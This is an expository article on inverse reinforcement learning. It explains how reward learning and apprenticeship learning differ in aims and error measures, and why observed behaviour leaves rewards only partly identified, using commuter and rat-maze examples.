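# Reward learning and apprenticeship learning: two reasons for inverse reinforcement learning

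## The inverse problem and the two reasons for posing it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an engineer writes the reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to collect the reward.

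People pose the inverse problem for two reasons. Some want to know what the observed agent values, for example what a mouse is looking for in a maze, or how much a driver will give up to avoid a traffic jam. Others want to train a new agent, usually a machine, to do what an expert does, and they infer the reward only as a means to that end. Both groups use much the same mathematics and often the same algorithms, so it is easy to mistake success at one aim for success at the other.

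### The forward problem

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which models an agent making a sequence of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. An example is a commuter driving home from work. The *states* are the situations she can be in: at the junction outside the office, on a clear motorway, in a motorway jam, on the back road, or at home. The *actions* are what she can do in each state. She has a real choice only at the junction, where she can take the motorway or the back road. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. In this example, the back road is always passable, and the motorway is clear with probability 0.8 and jammed with probability 0.2. The process is called "Markov" because it makes the simplifying assumption that these probabilities depend only on her current state and action, not on how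 she got there.

Now the *reward*. Suppose a clear motorway costs her 2, the back road 4 and a jam 10, and that getting home is worth 10. She also cares more about what comes soon than about what comes late, and a *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, expresses this. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps ahead for 0.81. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "always take the motorway". (Economists use the word for taxes and regulations, which have nothing to do with this sense.) The *value* of a policy is the discounted total of reward that it brings on average from a given starting state:

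V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

This comes to 0.9 × (0.8 × −2 + 0.2 × −10) + 0.81 × 10 = 4.86 for the motorway and 0.9 × −4 + 0.81 × 10 = 4.50 for the back road. The motorway is only 0.36 better, so "always take the motorway" is her optimal policy.

In larger problems nobody can add up every possible future, so the standard methods work one step at a time. They assign each action a in state s a value Q(s, a), which is the reward available now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, on the assumption that the agent chooses optimally from then on:

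Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P stands for the dynamics, and V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′. The two Q-values at the junction are 4.86 and 4.50. Solving the forward problem means computing Q-values from the rewards and the dynamics, then using them to get a policy.

### Turning it round

An observer at the office window sees the car turn onto the motorway every evening. He knows the roads, the odds of a jam, and every reward except the driver's penalty for being in a jam. The motorway is her better choice as long as that penalty is less than 12. So he learns that the penalty is below 12, but he can't tell whether it is 3 or 11 however many more evenings he watches, because many rewards fit the same behaviour even in a problem this small.

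The general definition in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) has the same parts. It starts with a Markov decision process without a reward function and a set of trajectories, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. The problem is to find the reward function that best explains those trajectories. In an example from the chapter on the subject in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert supplies routes through a city, but the reward that makes those routes good is unknown.

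Inverse reinforcement learning had a forerunner in control engineering, where Rudolf Kalman posed a closely related "inverse optimal control" problem in 1964. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, introduced the idea to machine learning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Russell's definition of the task as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Once researchers translated the definition into decision processes, the data usually became one policy in one environment with fixed dynamics, without the variety of circumstances. That variety would help in the commuter example, because the observer could narrow the range if he could also watch her on evenings when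 jams were more likely.

Real drivers do not take the better road every evening, and a theory that required them to would fail at the first exception. Much of the work on IRL therefore links reward to behaviour through the *softmax choice rule*, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value: P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), where the sum runs over all the actions b available to the agent in state s. The number β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows the rule approaches "always take the best action". The commuter takes the motorway on 59% of evenings if β is 1, and on 97% if β is 10. The rule is also called the Boltzmann policy or multinomial logit, and Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a "temperature"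 equal to 1/β. Interpretations of the rule differ. Ramachandran and Amir treat their version of β as the observer's degree of confidence that the agent picks good actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists suppose the agent always picks the best action, but the observer cannot see everything that made it best that day. The economists' Q-values therefore also allow for such unseen influences on later choices.

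An observer can learn more from the wavering commuter than from the consistent one. With β = 1, a driver who gives a jam a penalty of 3 would take the motorway on 83% of evenings, while a driver who gives it a penalty of 10 would take it on 59%. Given enough evenings, the observer can tell the two apart by how often they take the motorway. But the observer must know β, and most methods assume a value for it.

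### Bees, birds and drivers

Russell gave both reasons when he posed the question, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the first paper to answer it with algorithms, gave them too. Ng and Russell wrote that IRL might be useful for apprenticeship learning and for "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system".

These natural systems were animals and people. By the mid-1990s reinforcement learning had become a serious model of how animals learn. The reading list of the entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* (2011) includes two such models from 1995, one by Montague, Dayan and colleagues of how bees forage and one by Doya and Sejnowski of how birds learn to sing. Such a model needs a reward function, which the modeller ordinarily supplies. A bee's reward function would obviously include nectar,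 but foraging also takes time and energy and exposes the bee to predators. Nobody can say in advance how many drops of nectar make up for another hundred metres in the open. These weights are facts about the bee that the modeller has to discover. Arora and Doshi report that Russell thought of IRL as a source of computational models of human and animal behaviour because such models are hard to write by hand.

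People who trade off several things present the same difficulty. Someone choosing between jobs weighs pay against hours and commute, and an economist would want to know the exchange rates between them. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), liken IRL to the study of revealed preferences in psychology and economics, the old idea that choices show what the chooser prefers. Economists working in structural estimation had been inferring rewards from sequences of choices since the 1980s, with no contact with machine learning.

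The engineering motive is that reward functions can be hard to write by hand. A reward function for driving well must balance speed, following distance, choice of lane, how often to change lanes and how close to keep to the kerb. The *Encyclopedia* entry notes that engineers often spend a good deal of effort adjusting such a function until its optimal policy is the behaviour they had in mind. In Arora and Doshi's example, a car has to let another merge onto a motorway, and the reward is +1 for any action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars near the junction and −1 for any action that increases it. This makes the cars match speeds but ignores the gap between them and the gap to the car behind, each of which requires another term and more tuning. Any competent driver, however, can demonstrate the manoeuvre. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*,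 illustrates the difficulty of specifying a reward by asking what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Parr adds that where rewards are grounded in real things, as in finance, the designer already has the objective, so learning it from somebody's behaviour makes less obvious sense.

A program could learn directly from demonstrations which action the expert takes in each state. Ng and Russell's reason for inferring a reward instead, quoted by Alexander (2018) in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy copied from a commuter's drive home is a list of turns, which is useless when the road closes. A driver who knows what the commuter minds, and how much, can plan another route. This is a good argument, but it requires the inferred reward to be right about what matters on the new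 route, and a reward that merely reproduces the old turns may not be. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later built a method that uses IRL to learn the task without needing to find the expert's actual reward.

### Two measures of success

Ramachandran and Amir gave the two tasks the names "reward learning" and "apprenticeship learning" and, more usefully, gave each its own measure of error.

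Reward learning is an estimation task. There is a real reward function R, the method returns an estimate R̂, and the error is the distance between them. Ramachandran and Amir use either the sum of the absolute differences across states or the squared distance. This defines the aim exactly, but it has two defects as a working test. The first is that some differences between reward functions don't matter. Doubling every number in the commuter's reward doesn't change how she drives, so the raw distance can be large when there is no real error. Arora and Doshi reject the direct comparison for this reason. The second, more serious defect is that computing the distance requires R, which nobody has for a living animal or person.

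In a simulation, the true reward is known. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, drew the rewards, and created artificial agents that behaved well but not perfectly. One kind had stopped learning just short of the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. They ran their own method and Ng and Russell's on the agents' trajectories and measured the reward error and the loss in performance separately. Their method did better on both measures. This is a fair comparison of the algorithms, but it cannot show how well either would work on a creature whose reward was not specified by anyone.

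Outside the simulator, an inferred reward has to be judged by its predictions. The mildest test is to hold back part of the data and see whether the reward predicts the choices in it. A harder test is to change the circumstances and see whether it predicts what the agent does then. Suppose a jam costs the commuter 10, but the observer estimates 3. On ordinary evenings, both values predict that she will take the motorway. Then roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 20% to 30%. The motorway now costs her 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 on average, more than the back road's 4, so she switches. The observer's estimate puts the motorway at 2.3 and predicts that she will stay on it. Held-back data from ordinary evenings would never have exposed this mistake, which is why a response to an intervention is better evidence about a reward than any amount of the same behaviour.

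Apprenticeship learning has a different yardstick, *regret*. It is the value that the expert obtains minus the value that the new agent obtains:

regret = V(expert's policy) − V(new agent's policy)

Both values are computed under the expert's reward, which nobody knows. The estimate R̂ does not appear in the formula and matters only through the policy that the new agent derives from it. Arora and Doshi arrive at much the same quantity by elimination. After rejecting the distance between rewards, they also reject counting the states in which the two policies agree, because a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the whole task while barely changing the count. The difference in value reflects such a failure. It is also zero when the two policies differ but are both optimal, which is appropriate for this purpose.

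Some papers, including *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), replace the expert in the regret formula with the best possible policy. The two definitions agree for a flawless expert but not for one who follows the softmax rule, because such an expert sometimes takes an inferior action that the apprentice need not copy. The commuter who takes the motorway on 59% of evenings gets an average value of about 4.71. A machine that has learned her preferences and always takes the motorway gets 4.86, so its regret measured against her is negative.

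The two measures can rank the same pair of estimates in opposite orders. The observer who estimates the penalty for a jam at 3, when it is 10, is wrong by 7. A self-driving car trained on his estimate still takes the motorway, which is the best policy, so its regret is zero. Another observer watches during a week when the commuter mostly takes the back road, and estimates the penalty at 12.5. She is wrong by only 2.5, but a car trained on her estimate takes the back road every evening, with a regret of 0.36 each time. Her estimate is therefore the better description of the commuter's preferences, even though his produces the better car.

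Bajgar and colleagues encountered this divergence when they asked which demonstrations to request from an expert whose time is scarce. Their "reward-learning objective", meant for cases such as understanding the motives of mice in a maze or the preferences of drivers, is to reduce the uncertainty (formally, the entropy) that remains about the reward after all the demonstrations. Their "apprenticeship-learning objective" is to find a policy that performs well. Progress on one usually brings progress on the other. But once the learner knows that one action is worse than another in some state, an apprentice gains nothing more from watching the expert there, while somebody studying the reward may still want to know how much worse. Because the two objectives require different data, researchers have to choose their aim before they start collecting. Bajgar and colleagues criticise a 2009 rule by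 Lopes and colleagues because it sends the learner to states where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain, including states where the best action is already clear.

A result by Ramachandran and Amir seems to support the opposite view. They represent the observer's knowledge as a probability distribution over reward functions, and prove that the policy with the least expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward under that distribution. For any fixed policy, the dynamics determine how often, after discounting, the agent visits each state, so the policy's value is a sum of the rewards weighted by those visits. The expected value of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the expected rewards, so the policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the highest expected value. Since the average reward is also the estimate with the least expected squared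 error, computing it serves both reward learning and apprenticeship learning.

An average estimate of the reward can be enough for apprenticeship learning but not for reward learning. Suppose the observer thinks the commuter's penalty for a jam is either 3 or 11, with equal probability. A car that plans with the average, 7, takes the motorway on an ordinary evening, which is the right choice under either value. But the observer is certain that the commuter's actual penalty isn't 7. A scientist would report both possible values and look for an evening when they lead to different choices, such as the evening of the roadworks, when a driver with one penalty would stay on the motorway and a driver with the other would leave it.

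### Whom one watches, and what a mistake costs

The two aims also differ in whose behaviour they study. Apprenticeship learning needs an expert, chosen for skill at the task and usually willing to demonstrate it repeatedly on request. Reward learning studies whichever agent's rewards are in question, skilled or not. Ramachandran and Amir's example is a poker program that studies its human opponents, who play imperfectly. It benefits from learning that one of them overvalues certain hands or is nervous about large sums. The program needs to learn these traits to beat its opponents, whereas someone using the same games to train a poker player would treat them as faults to filter out.

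The two uses produce different outputs. Reward learning produces a claim about what someone pursues and how much weight she gives each goal. Apprenticeship learning produces a policy for a task such as driving, flying or sorting parcels, and the policy's owner may never look at the reward learned along the way. Ratia and colleagues remarked in 2012 that most of the recent algorithms served apprenticeship learning and were less concerned with the actual reward. Skalse and Abate write in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that when IRL is a tool for imitation, the inferred preferences need not reflect the expert's real intentions so long as they help the imitation. When the purpose is to find out an agent's goals, they write, it is "of central importance" that the inferred preferences be the real ones. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification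 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) they conclude that the properties we should demand of an IRL method depend on what it is for.

An apprentice's mistakes reduce its performance, usually only a little. But in driving or robotics a single mistake can cause a crash, so Bajgar and colleagues look for a policy whose regret stays below a chosen limit with high probability, not just one that does well on average. Such mistakes at least tend to be visible, because one can run the machine, preferably in a simulator, and see what it does. A mistake in reward learning is a false belief about an animal or a person. It can go unnoticed while circumstances stay the same, then do harm when someone changes the roads or the prices and the belief leads them to expect the wrong response.

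Surveys also list a use that fits neither description neatly, which is learning another agent's reward in order to predict what it will do and act around it. Arora and Doshi give this use its own category, with examples that include forecasting taxi routes, anticipating pedestrians, and slipping past a security patrol after learning the patrollers' preferences and route. In their opening illustration, a self-driving car on an entry ramp models the driver already on the motorway so that it can merge safely. By its measure of success, this use belongs with the practical form of reward learning, which tests predictions of the observed agent's choices. Ramachandran and Amir also class their poker program as reward learning. Regret under the observed agent's reward is the wrong measure, because the intruder isn't trying to patrol well and the merging car has its own destination. Predicting choices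 is still a lenient standard. A merging car needs correct predictions only for the next few seconds of ordinary traffic, and a false reward that supplies them is good enough. It would need the real reward only if it had to predict how drivers would behave under conditions that its data did not cover.

### Terms with more than one meaning

"Reward learning" in Ramachandran and Amir's sense is IRL done to find out what the observed agent pursues. Today the phrase more often covers any method that learns a reward from data in order to train a system with it. Chatbot developers, for example, ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the chatbot to score well on that model. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses the phrase this way for methods that cope with imperfect experts by learning a reward from a ranking. Reward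 learning in this wider sense aims at a better-trained system, so its measure of success is much closer to that of apprenticeship learning. Some of these learned rewards do not describe any agent. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) contrasts IRL, which explains demonstrated behaviour through rewards, with models that score a robot's progress on a task from its camera images. Such a score can be accurate whether or not the robot works the way a human demonstrator would.

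"Apprenticeship learning" is used no more consistently. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), it is one approach to the IRL problem, in which the learner infers a reward that is useful for matching a human's behaviour. Rawat and Rust list it among the names for copying an expert's decision rule directly, with no reward and no assumption that the expert acts optimally. The survey of imitation learning makes IRL a subcategory of imitation, whereas *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that researchers have not agreed on the scope of these terms and adopts the convention that IRL learns the reward and imitation learning learns the policy. This convention sorts methods by what they compute, not by their purpose. A laboratory can compute a reward purely to get a policy, so a paper with "inverse reinforcement learning" in its title may have either aim.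 A better guide to the aim is whether the researchers checked the inferred reward against the observed agent or measured how well a new agent did the job.

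## What observed behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

The observer at the office window could not tell a jam penalty of 3 from one of 11, however long he watched. The reward is not *identified*, meaning that under the stated assumptions even unlimited data would fit more than one reward function. Nearly every IRL problem has this difficulty, including those where the agent's choices vary and so reveal more about its reward. How much it matters depends on what the reward will be used for.

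### The condition for a policy to be optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first described the whole set of rewards that could explain a given behaviour. They gave the observer every advantage. He knows the dynamics, the discount factor and what the agent does in every state, the agent never makes a mistake, and the reward depends only on the state. Number the actions so that the agent's own choice in each state is action 1. Its policy is then optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

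(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is a column listing the reward of each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of transition probabilities with one row per state. A state's row in P₁ gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes its usual action there, and its row in Pₐ gives the probabilities for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged.

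The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹ turns rewards into values. The value of a state under the policy is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The condition therefore reduces to P₁V ≥ PₐV, which means that in every state, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action. It is enough to check one departure from the policy at a time, because if no single departure increases the agent's value, a series of departures can't either.

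With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, all linear in R, so a computer can search them quickly. The inequalities define a region of possible rewards, as "the penalty is below 12" did in one dimension. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies the shape of this region. If any reward makes the agent's action strictly better than the alternatives in every state, then infinitely many do, even ignoring differences of scale. For some policies no such reward exists. One example is an animal that can move freely between two rooms but always stays in the one it is in. Staying in room A requires A to be at least as good as B, and staying in B requires the reverse, so only equal rewards fit. In practice, a small error in the estimated dynamics can remove the fit altogether in cases like this.

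### The all-zero reward and the maximum-margin program

If every entry of R is 0, the left side of the condition is 0, and the condition holds for any policy in any environment. An agent that values nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever it does is optimal. This is also true if the reward is equal in all states. Anything a bee does is therefore consistent with the hypothesis that it is indifferent to everything. That hypothesis is useless for both aims because it explains nothing about the bee, and a machine trained on it might do anything.

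Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, among all the rewards that satisfy the condition, the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals. Their linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently, is to

maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R]ₛ − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. The bracket is the margin by which the agent's action beats alternative a in state s, and the minimum picks out the closest rival. The bound R_max is necessary because doubling a reward doubles every margin, so without a bound the program could go on for ever. The number λ sets a charge on the total size of the reward. As Alexander's article in The Gradient illustrates, raising it produces a simpler reward that is zero in most states.

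In a simple example, a rat stands at a junction in a maze. The left door leads to room X, the right door leads to room Y, and the run ends in either room. The rat always turns left. Since only the choice at the junction matters, the optimality condition reduces to R(X) ≥ R(Y), and the program maximises R(X) − R(Y) − λ(|R(X)| + |R(Y)|). If the bound on the size of each reward is 10 and λ is below 1, the answer is +10 for X and −10 for Y. If λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero. The rat's behaviour shows only that it likes X at least as much as Y. The −10 implies that it also strongly dislikes Y, but the strength of that dislike depends entirely on the bound the engineer picked.

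For training a robot, this is a sensible way to choose a reward, because a wide margin makes it clear which action to take and exaggerated reward values do no harm. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rule to the economist's idea of opportunity cost, the value of the best option that one gives up. But an animal's real preferences need not be as strong as possible, and they are weak when it chooses between two nearly equal patches of food. Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee for their own variant of the program also concerns reproducing the policy. They prove that, where a strictly separating reward exists, a number of observations that grows roughly as n² log(nk) is enough to find a reward that makes the observed policy optimal under the true dynamics, though that reward could still be quite unlike the agent's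 own.

### More unknowns than observations

Like the wavering commuter, an agent that follows the softmax choice rule reveals more about its reward than one that never errs, but its behaviour may still not fully determine that reward.

Observed behaviour can't uniquely determine a reward that may depend on both state and action, because such a reward has more free numbers than a policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, since the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The reward has |S||A|, which is one more for every state. In a maze with 100 junctions and four directions at each, an observer can measure 300 numbers but has to find 400.

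Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what the missing numbers are. They use the economists' form of the softmax rule, in which the agent's values allow for its own later wavering. Machine-learning researchers explain the wavering differently, by a bonus that the agent receives for varying its actions, but arrive at the same form. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that data on states and actions can never distinguish the two accounts. With β = 1, and with π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, the value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b)), and the softmax rule becomes

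log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Substituting the earlier formula for Q, with this V in it, and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer can measure the choice probabilities and the dynamics, and he knows γ by assumption, but he never sees V, which holds one value for each of the |S| states. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values of V, the formula returns a reward under which the observed policy is exactly what the agent would do. An action attracts the agent partly for its immediate reward and partly for the value of the states it may lead to, and the choice probabilities reflect only the sum.

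The easiest choice is to set V to zero everywhere, which leaves R(s, a) = log π(a | s). This reward, the logarithm of the choice probabilities, fits the behaviour perfectly. The exponentials of these rewards are the probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the values are zero, as assumed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this reward as the starting point of its method.

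For the commuter who takes the motorway on 59% of evenings, the log-probability reward is −0.53 for taking the motorway, −0.89 for taking the back road and 0 for everything else. It reproduces her behaviour exactly, but it includes no penalty for jams and no reward for getting home. It therefore predicts that she will still take the motorway on 59% of evenings during the roadworks. Under her real reward, which has a jam penalty of 10, she would take it on 41%.

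A perfect fit to the softmax model is also no evidence that the agent is pursuing anything. In a single environment, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that fits any policy in which every action has some chance of being chosen, including the policy of a machine that tosses a coin at each junction.

### Potential-based shaping

The rewards that fit the same behaviour differ from one another in a regular way, which Ng and colleagues had described in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Over a whole trajectory the additions come to

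[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

For every state after the first, the agent gains the potential on entering and loses it on leaving, and the two amounts cancel after discounting. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot choose where it starts. All courses of action therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking and the agent's behaviour do not change.

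This is potential-based shaping. Cao and colleagues' formula is one instance. It starts from the log-probability reward and applies the potential Φ = −V, averaged over possible next states. Adding a constant to every reward is another instance.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that, when β and the dynamics are fixed, there is only one other way to change a reward without changing softmax behaviour. They call it S′-redistribution, and it applies when the reward may depend on which state the agent reaches next. The agent chooses before it knows the outcome, so only the average reward of an action affects its choice. One can therefore raise the reward of one possible outcome and lower that of another, provided the average stays the same, and assign any reward to outcomes that never happen.

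### Two explanations of a left turn

Two hypotheses can explain why the rat turns left. Both use a discount factor of 0.9. Under hypothesis 1, room X contains food worth 10. The rat gets it one step after choosing, so turning left has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under hypothesis 2, the rat doesn't care about room X, but turning left is itself worth 9. Either way, left has a value of 9 and right has a value of 0. Under both hypotheses, a rat that always takes the better option turns left every time, and a softmax rat with β = 1 turns right about once in 8,100 runs.

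Shaping turns one hypothesis into the other. If room X has a potential of 10 and everything else has a potential of 0, moving from the junction into X adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and leaving X subtracts 10, which cancels the reward for the food. This leaves only a reward of 9 for moving from the junction into X. In this maze the rat can do that only by turning left, so this is the same as a reward of 9 for turning left. A reward of 5 for the food and 4.5 for the turn also gives turning left a value of 9. So does any other mixture in which 0.9 times the food reward plus the turn reward equals 9.

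Now swap where the doors lead, so that the left door opens on Y and the right door on X.

| Layout and hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | The rat turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, food in X worth 10 | 9 | 0 | left |
| Original, turning left worth 9 | 9 | 0 | left |
| Swapped, food in X worth 10 | 0 | 9 | right |
| Swapped, turning left worth 9 | 9 | 0 | left |

The hypotheses now make opposite predictions. A few runs in the swapped maze would therefore show a biologist what the rat is after, whereas a thousand more in the original maze would not. She has to let the rat learn the new layout first, because a hungry rat that doesn't know about the swap will also turn left, and she would wrongly conclude that it likes turning left.

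Someone who wants a robot to run the original maze as the rat does not need the experiment. A robot trained on either hypothesis turns left and has zero regret. The log-probability reward would work equally well, and it requires no theory about the rat. An engineer comparing two imperfect robots does not need the true reward either. Suppose one robot turns left 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their values are 8.1 and 5.4 under both hypotheses, a difference of 2.7. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, for softmax behaviour, every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. This is because the cancellation above shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount.

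The choice of reward starts to matter to the engineer when the robot has to work in a maze with a different layout. Rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well may call for different policies there, so the engineer needs a further criterion for choosing which policy to deploy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this problem.

### How much ambiguity a purpose can tolerate

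Skalse and colleagues turned this contrast between the biologist and the engineer into a general test. Data are good enough for a particular use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same output in that use. By this test, the rat's choices in the original maze are enough to find the best policy for that maze, but not to predict how the rat would respond to a swap.

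By this test, recordings of behaviour are usually good enough for training an agent in the environment where they were made. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for perfectly optimal experts and for both of the usual softmax models, given plentiful data. Data from an optimal expert leave the reward much more ambiguous than data from a softmax one. The reward can change in any way that preserves which actions are best, and it is almost unconstrained in states the expert never visits. This ambiguity does not harm an apprentice that needs only the best actions, and only in the states it will visit. The result assumes that when several actions tie for best, the expert takes each of them some of the time. This assumption rules out the all-zero reward, unless the expert sometimes takes every action.

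If the dynamics change for some states and actions, the original behaviour cannot reveal the average rewards of those actions in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any values chosen for these averages, some reward function produces them and still fits the original behaviour as well as the true reward does. S′-redistribution makes this possible. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, adding 100 to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 100 from the reward for reaching Y leaves the average unchanged. If the probability of reaching X rises to 60%, the same alteration adds 20 to the average.

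This is a worst case, and it depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Assuming that reward depends only on the current state and action rules out redistribution. It doesn't rule out shaping, which was enough to confuse the rat's appetite with its liking for left turns. Rawat and Rust count identification among the basic problems that economics and machine learning share. It is more pressing for economists, who mainly want to predict behaviour under changed conditions.

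### A second environment

The swapped maze suggests the general remedy of watching the same agent under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues' formula shows why this works. For each environment, it expresses the reward in terms of the unknown values of that environment's states. If two environments share the same reward, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. This gives |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknown values, so with three or more actions there are more equations than unknowns.

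The equations also have to be different enough from one another. A change to the reward goes unnoticed in both environments only if it amounts to shaping in each, that is, if there are potentials w and w̃ such that, for every state and action,

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

where the marks ˜ denote the second environment. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if this can happen only when at least one of the potentials is the same in all states. For such a pair, they prove that the two policies determine the reward up to the addition of a constant, if any reward fits both. The constant is harmless, because it never affects a choice. The theorem requires that the agent follow the softmax rule with a known β and that the observer know both policies, both sets of dynamics and both discount factors. (Agents that err in other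 ways are a separate problem.) It also requires the reward to be a function of state and action that is the same in both environments.

The swap in the rat's maze does not quite meet the condition. It lets the biologist separate the rat's preference for X over Y from its preference for left over right, as she wanted. But adding 5 to the worth of both rooms would not change the rat's behaviour in either layout, because it always ends up in one room or the other. She learns which room the rat prefers and by how much, but not whether it enjoys being in either.

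A second environment also makes it possible to refute the model. Some reward always fits a single policy, but there may be no reward that fits the policies from both environments. In that case, the agent was not following the assumed rule or its reward changed between the environments. In practice, noise is a problem when the two environments are nearly alike, because the equations nearly repeat one another and small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. Two very different mazes therefore give a more reliable estimate of the reward than two that barely pass the test.

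The remedy takes more work when the agent always acts optimally, and it determines slightly less about the reward. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and colleagues from 2016 and 2017 showing that observing such an agent in several suitably chosen environments can determine a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and the constant. The scale remains unknown because the agent behaves the same way however strong its preferences are.

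### Deadlines and assumptions about the reward

A single environment is sometimes enough if the task has a deadline. On the last move, the agent has no future to consider, so the softmax probabilities show how the immediate rewards of its actions compare. One move earlier, they reflect the immediate reward plus one step of future reward, and so on back to the start. Each number of moves remaining therefore acts a little like a separate environment. Kim and colleagues (2021) used this idea, assuming that nothing has any value after the deadline. Cao and colleagues restate their result and extend it to allow any final reward that the observer knows. The result applies to a softmax agent whose reward stays the same throughout the task, in an environment where each action has only one possible outcome and the time of the deadline is known.

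The result also requires that the agent can reach every state from its starting point and that the layout does not force a fixed rhythm on its moves. A chessboard forces such a rhythm if the agent must step to an adjacent square at every move, because it then always alternates between white and black. Adding c to the reward of every white square and subtracting c/γ from that of every black one leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so the reward stays undetermined. The agent no longer has to alternate if it can stand still on its starting square. If it can also reach every square within d moves, a deadline of d + 1 moves is long enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

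Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes, provided that each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as possible next states. The observer also needs the agent's choice probabilities for every number of moves remaining, so he has to record many time-limited runs rather than one long one.

If the reward itself may change during the task, the deadline no longer helps, because values are missing at every time step. Shehab and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward is simple. They give an algorithm that finds, exactly and in a reasonable time, the reward that changes as few times as possible while still fitting the policy. They also look for a reward built from as few features as possible. In small grid worlds, their rewards were easier to interpret than those of existing methods and carried over better to new settings. Finding out whether simplicity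 is a good guide to a real animal's reward requires evidence about the animal, which the algorithm doesn't provide.

A more common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, and some methods for extracting a transferable reward rely on it. In the rat's maze, this assumption rules out hypothesis 2 before the experiment begins. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only for policies that satisfy a demanding set of equations, so in larger problems the data can contradict the assumption. The left turns in the maze cannot contradict it, and a biologist who adopted it would conclude that room X holds food worth 10 even if the rat merely liked turning left.

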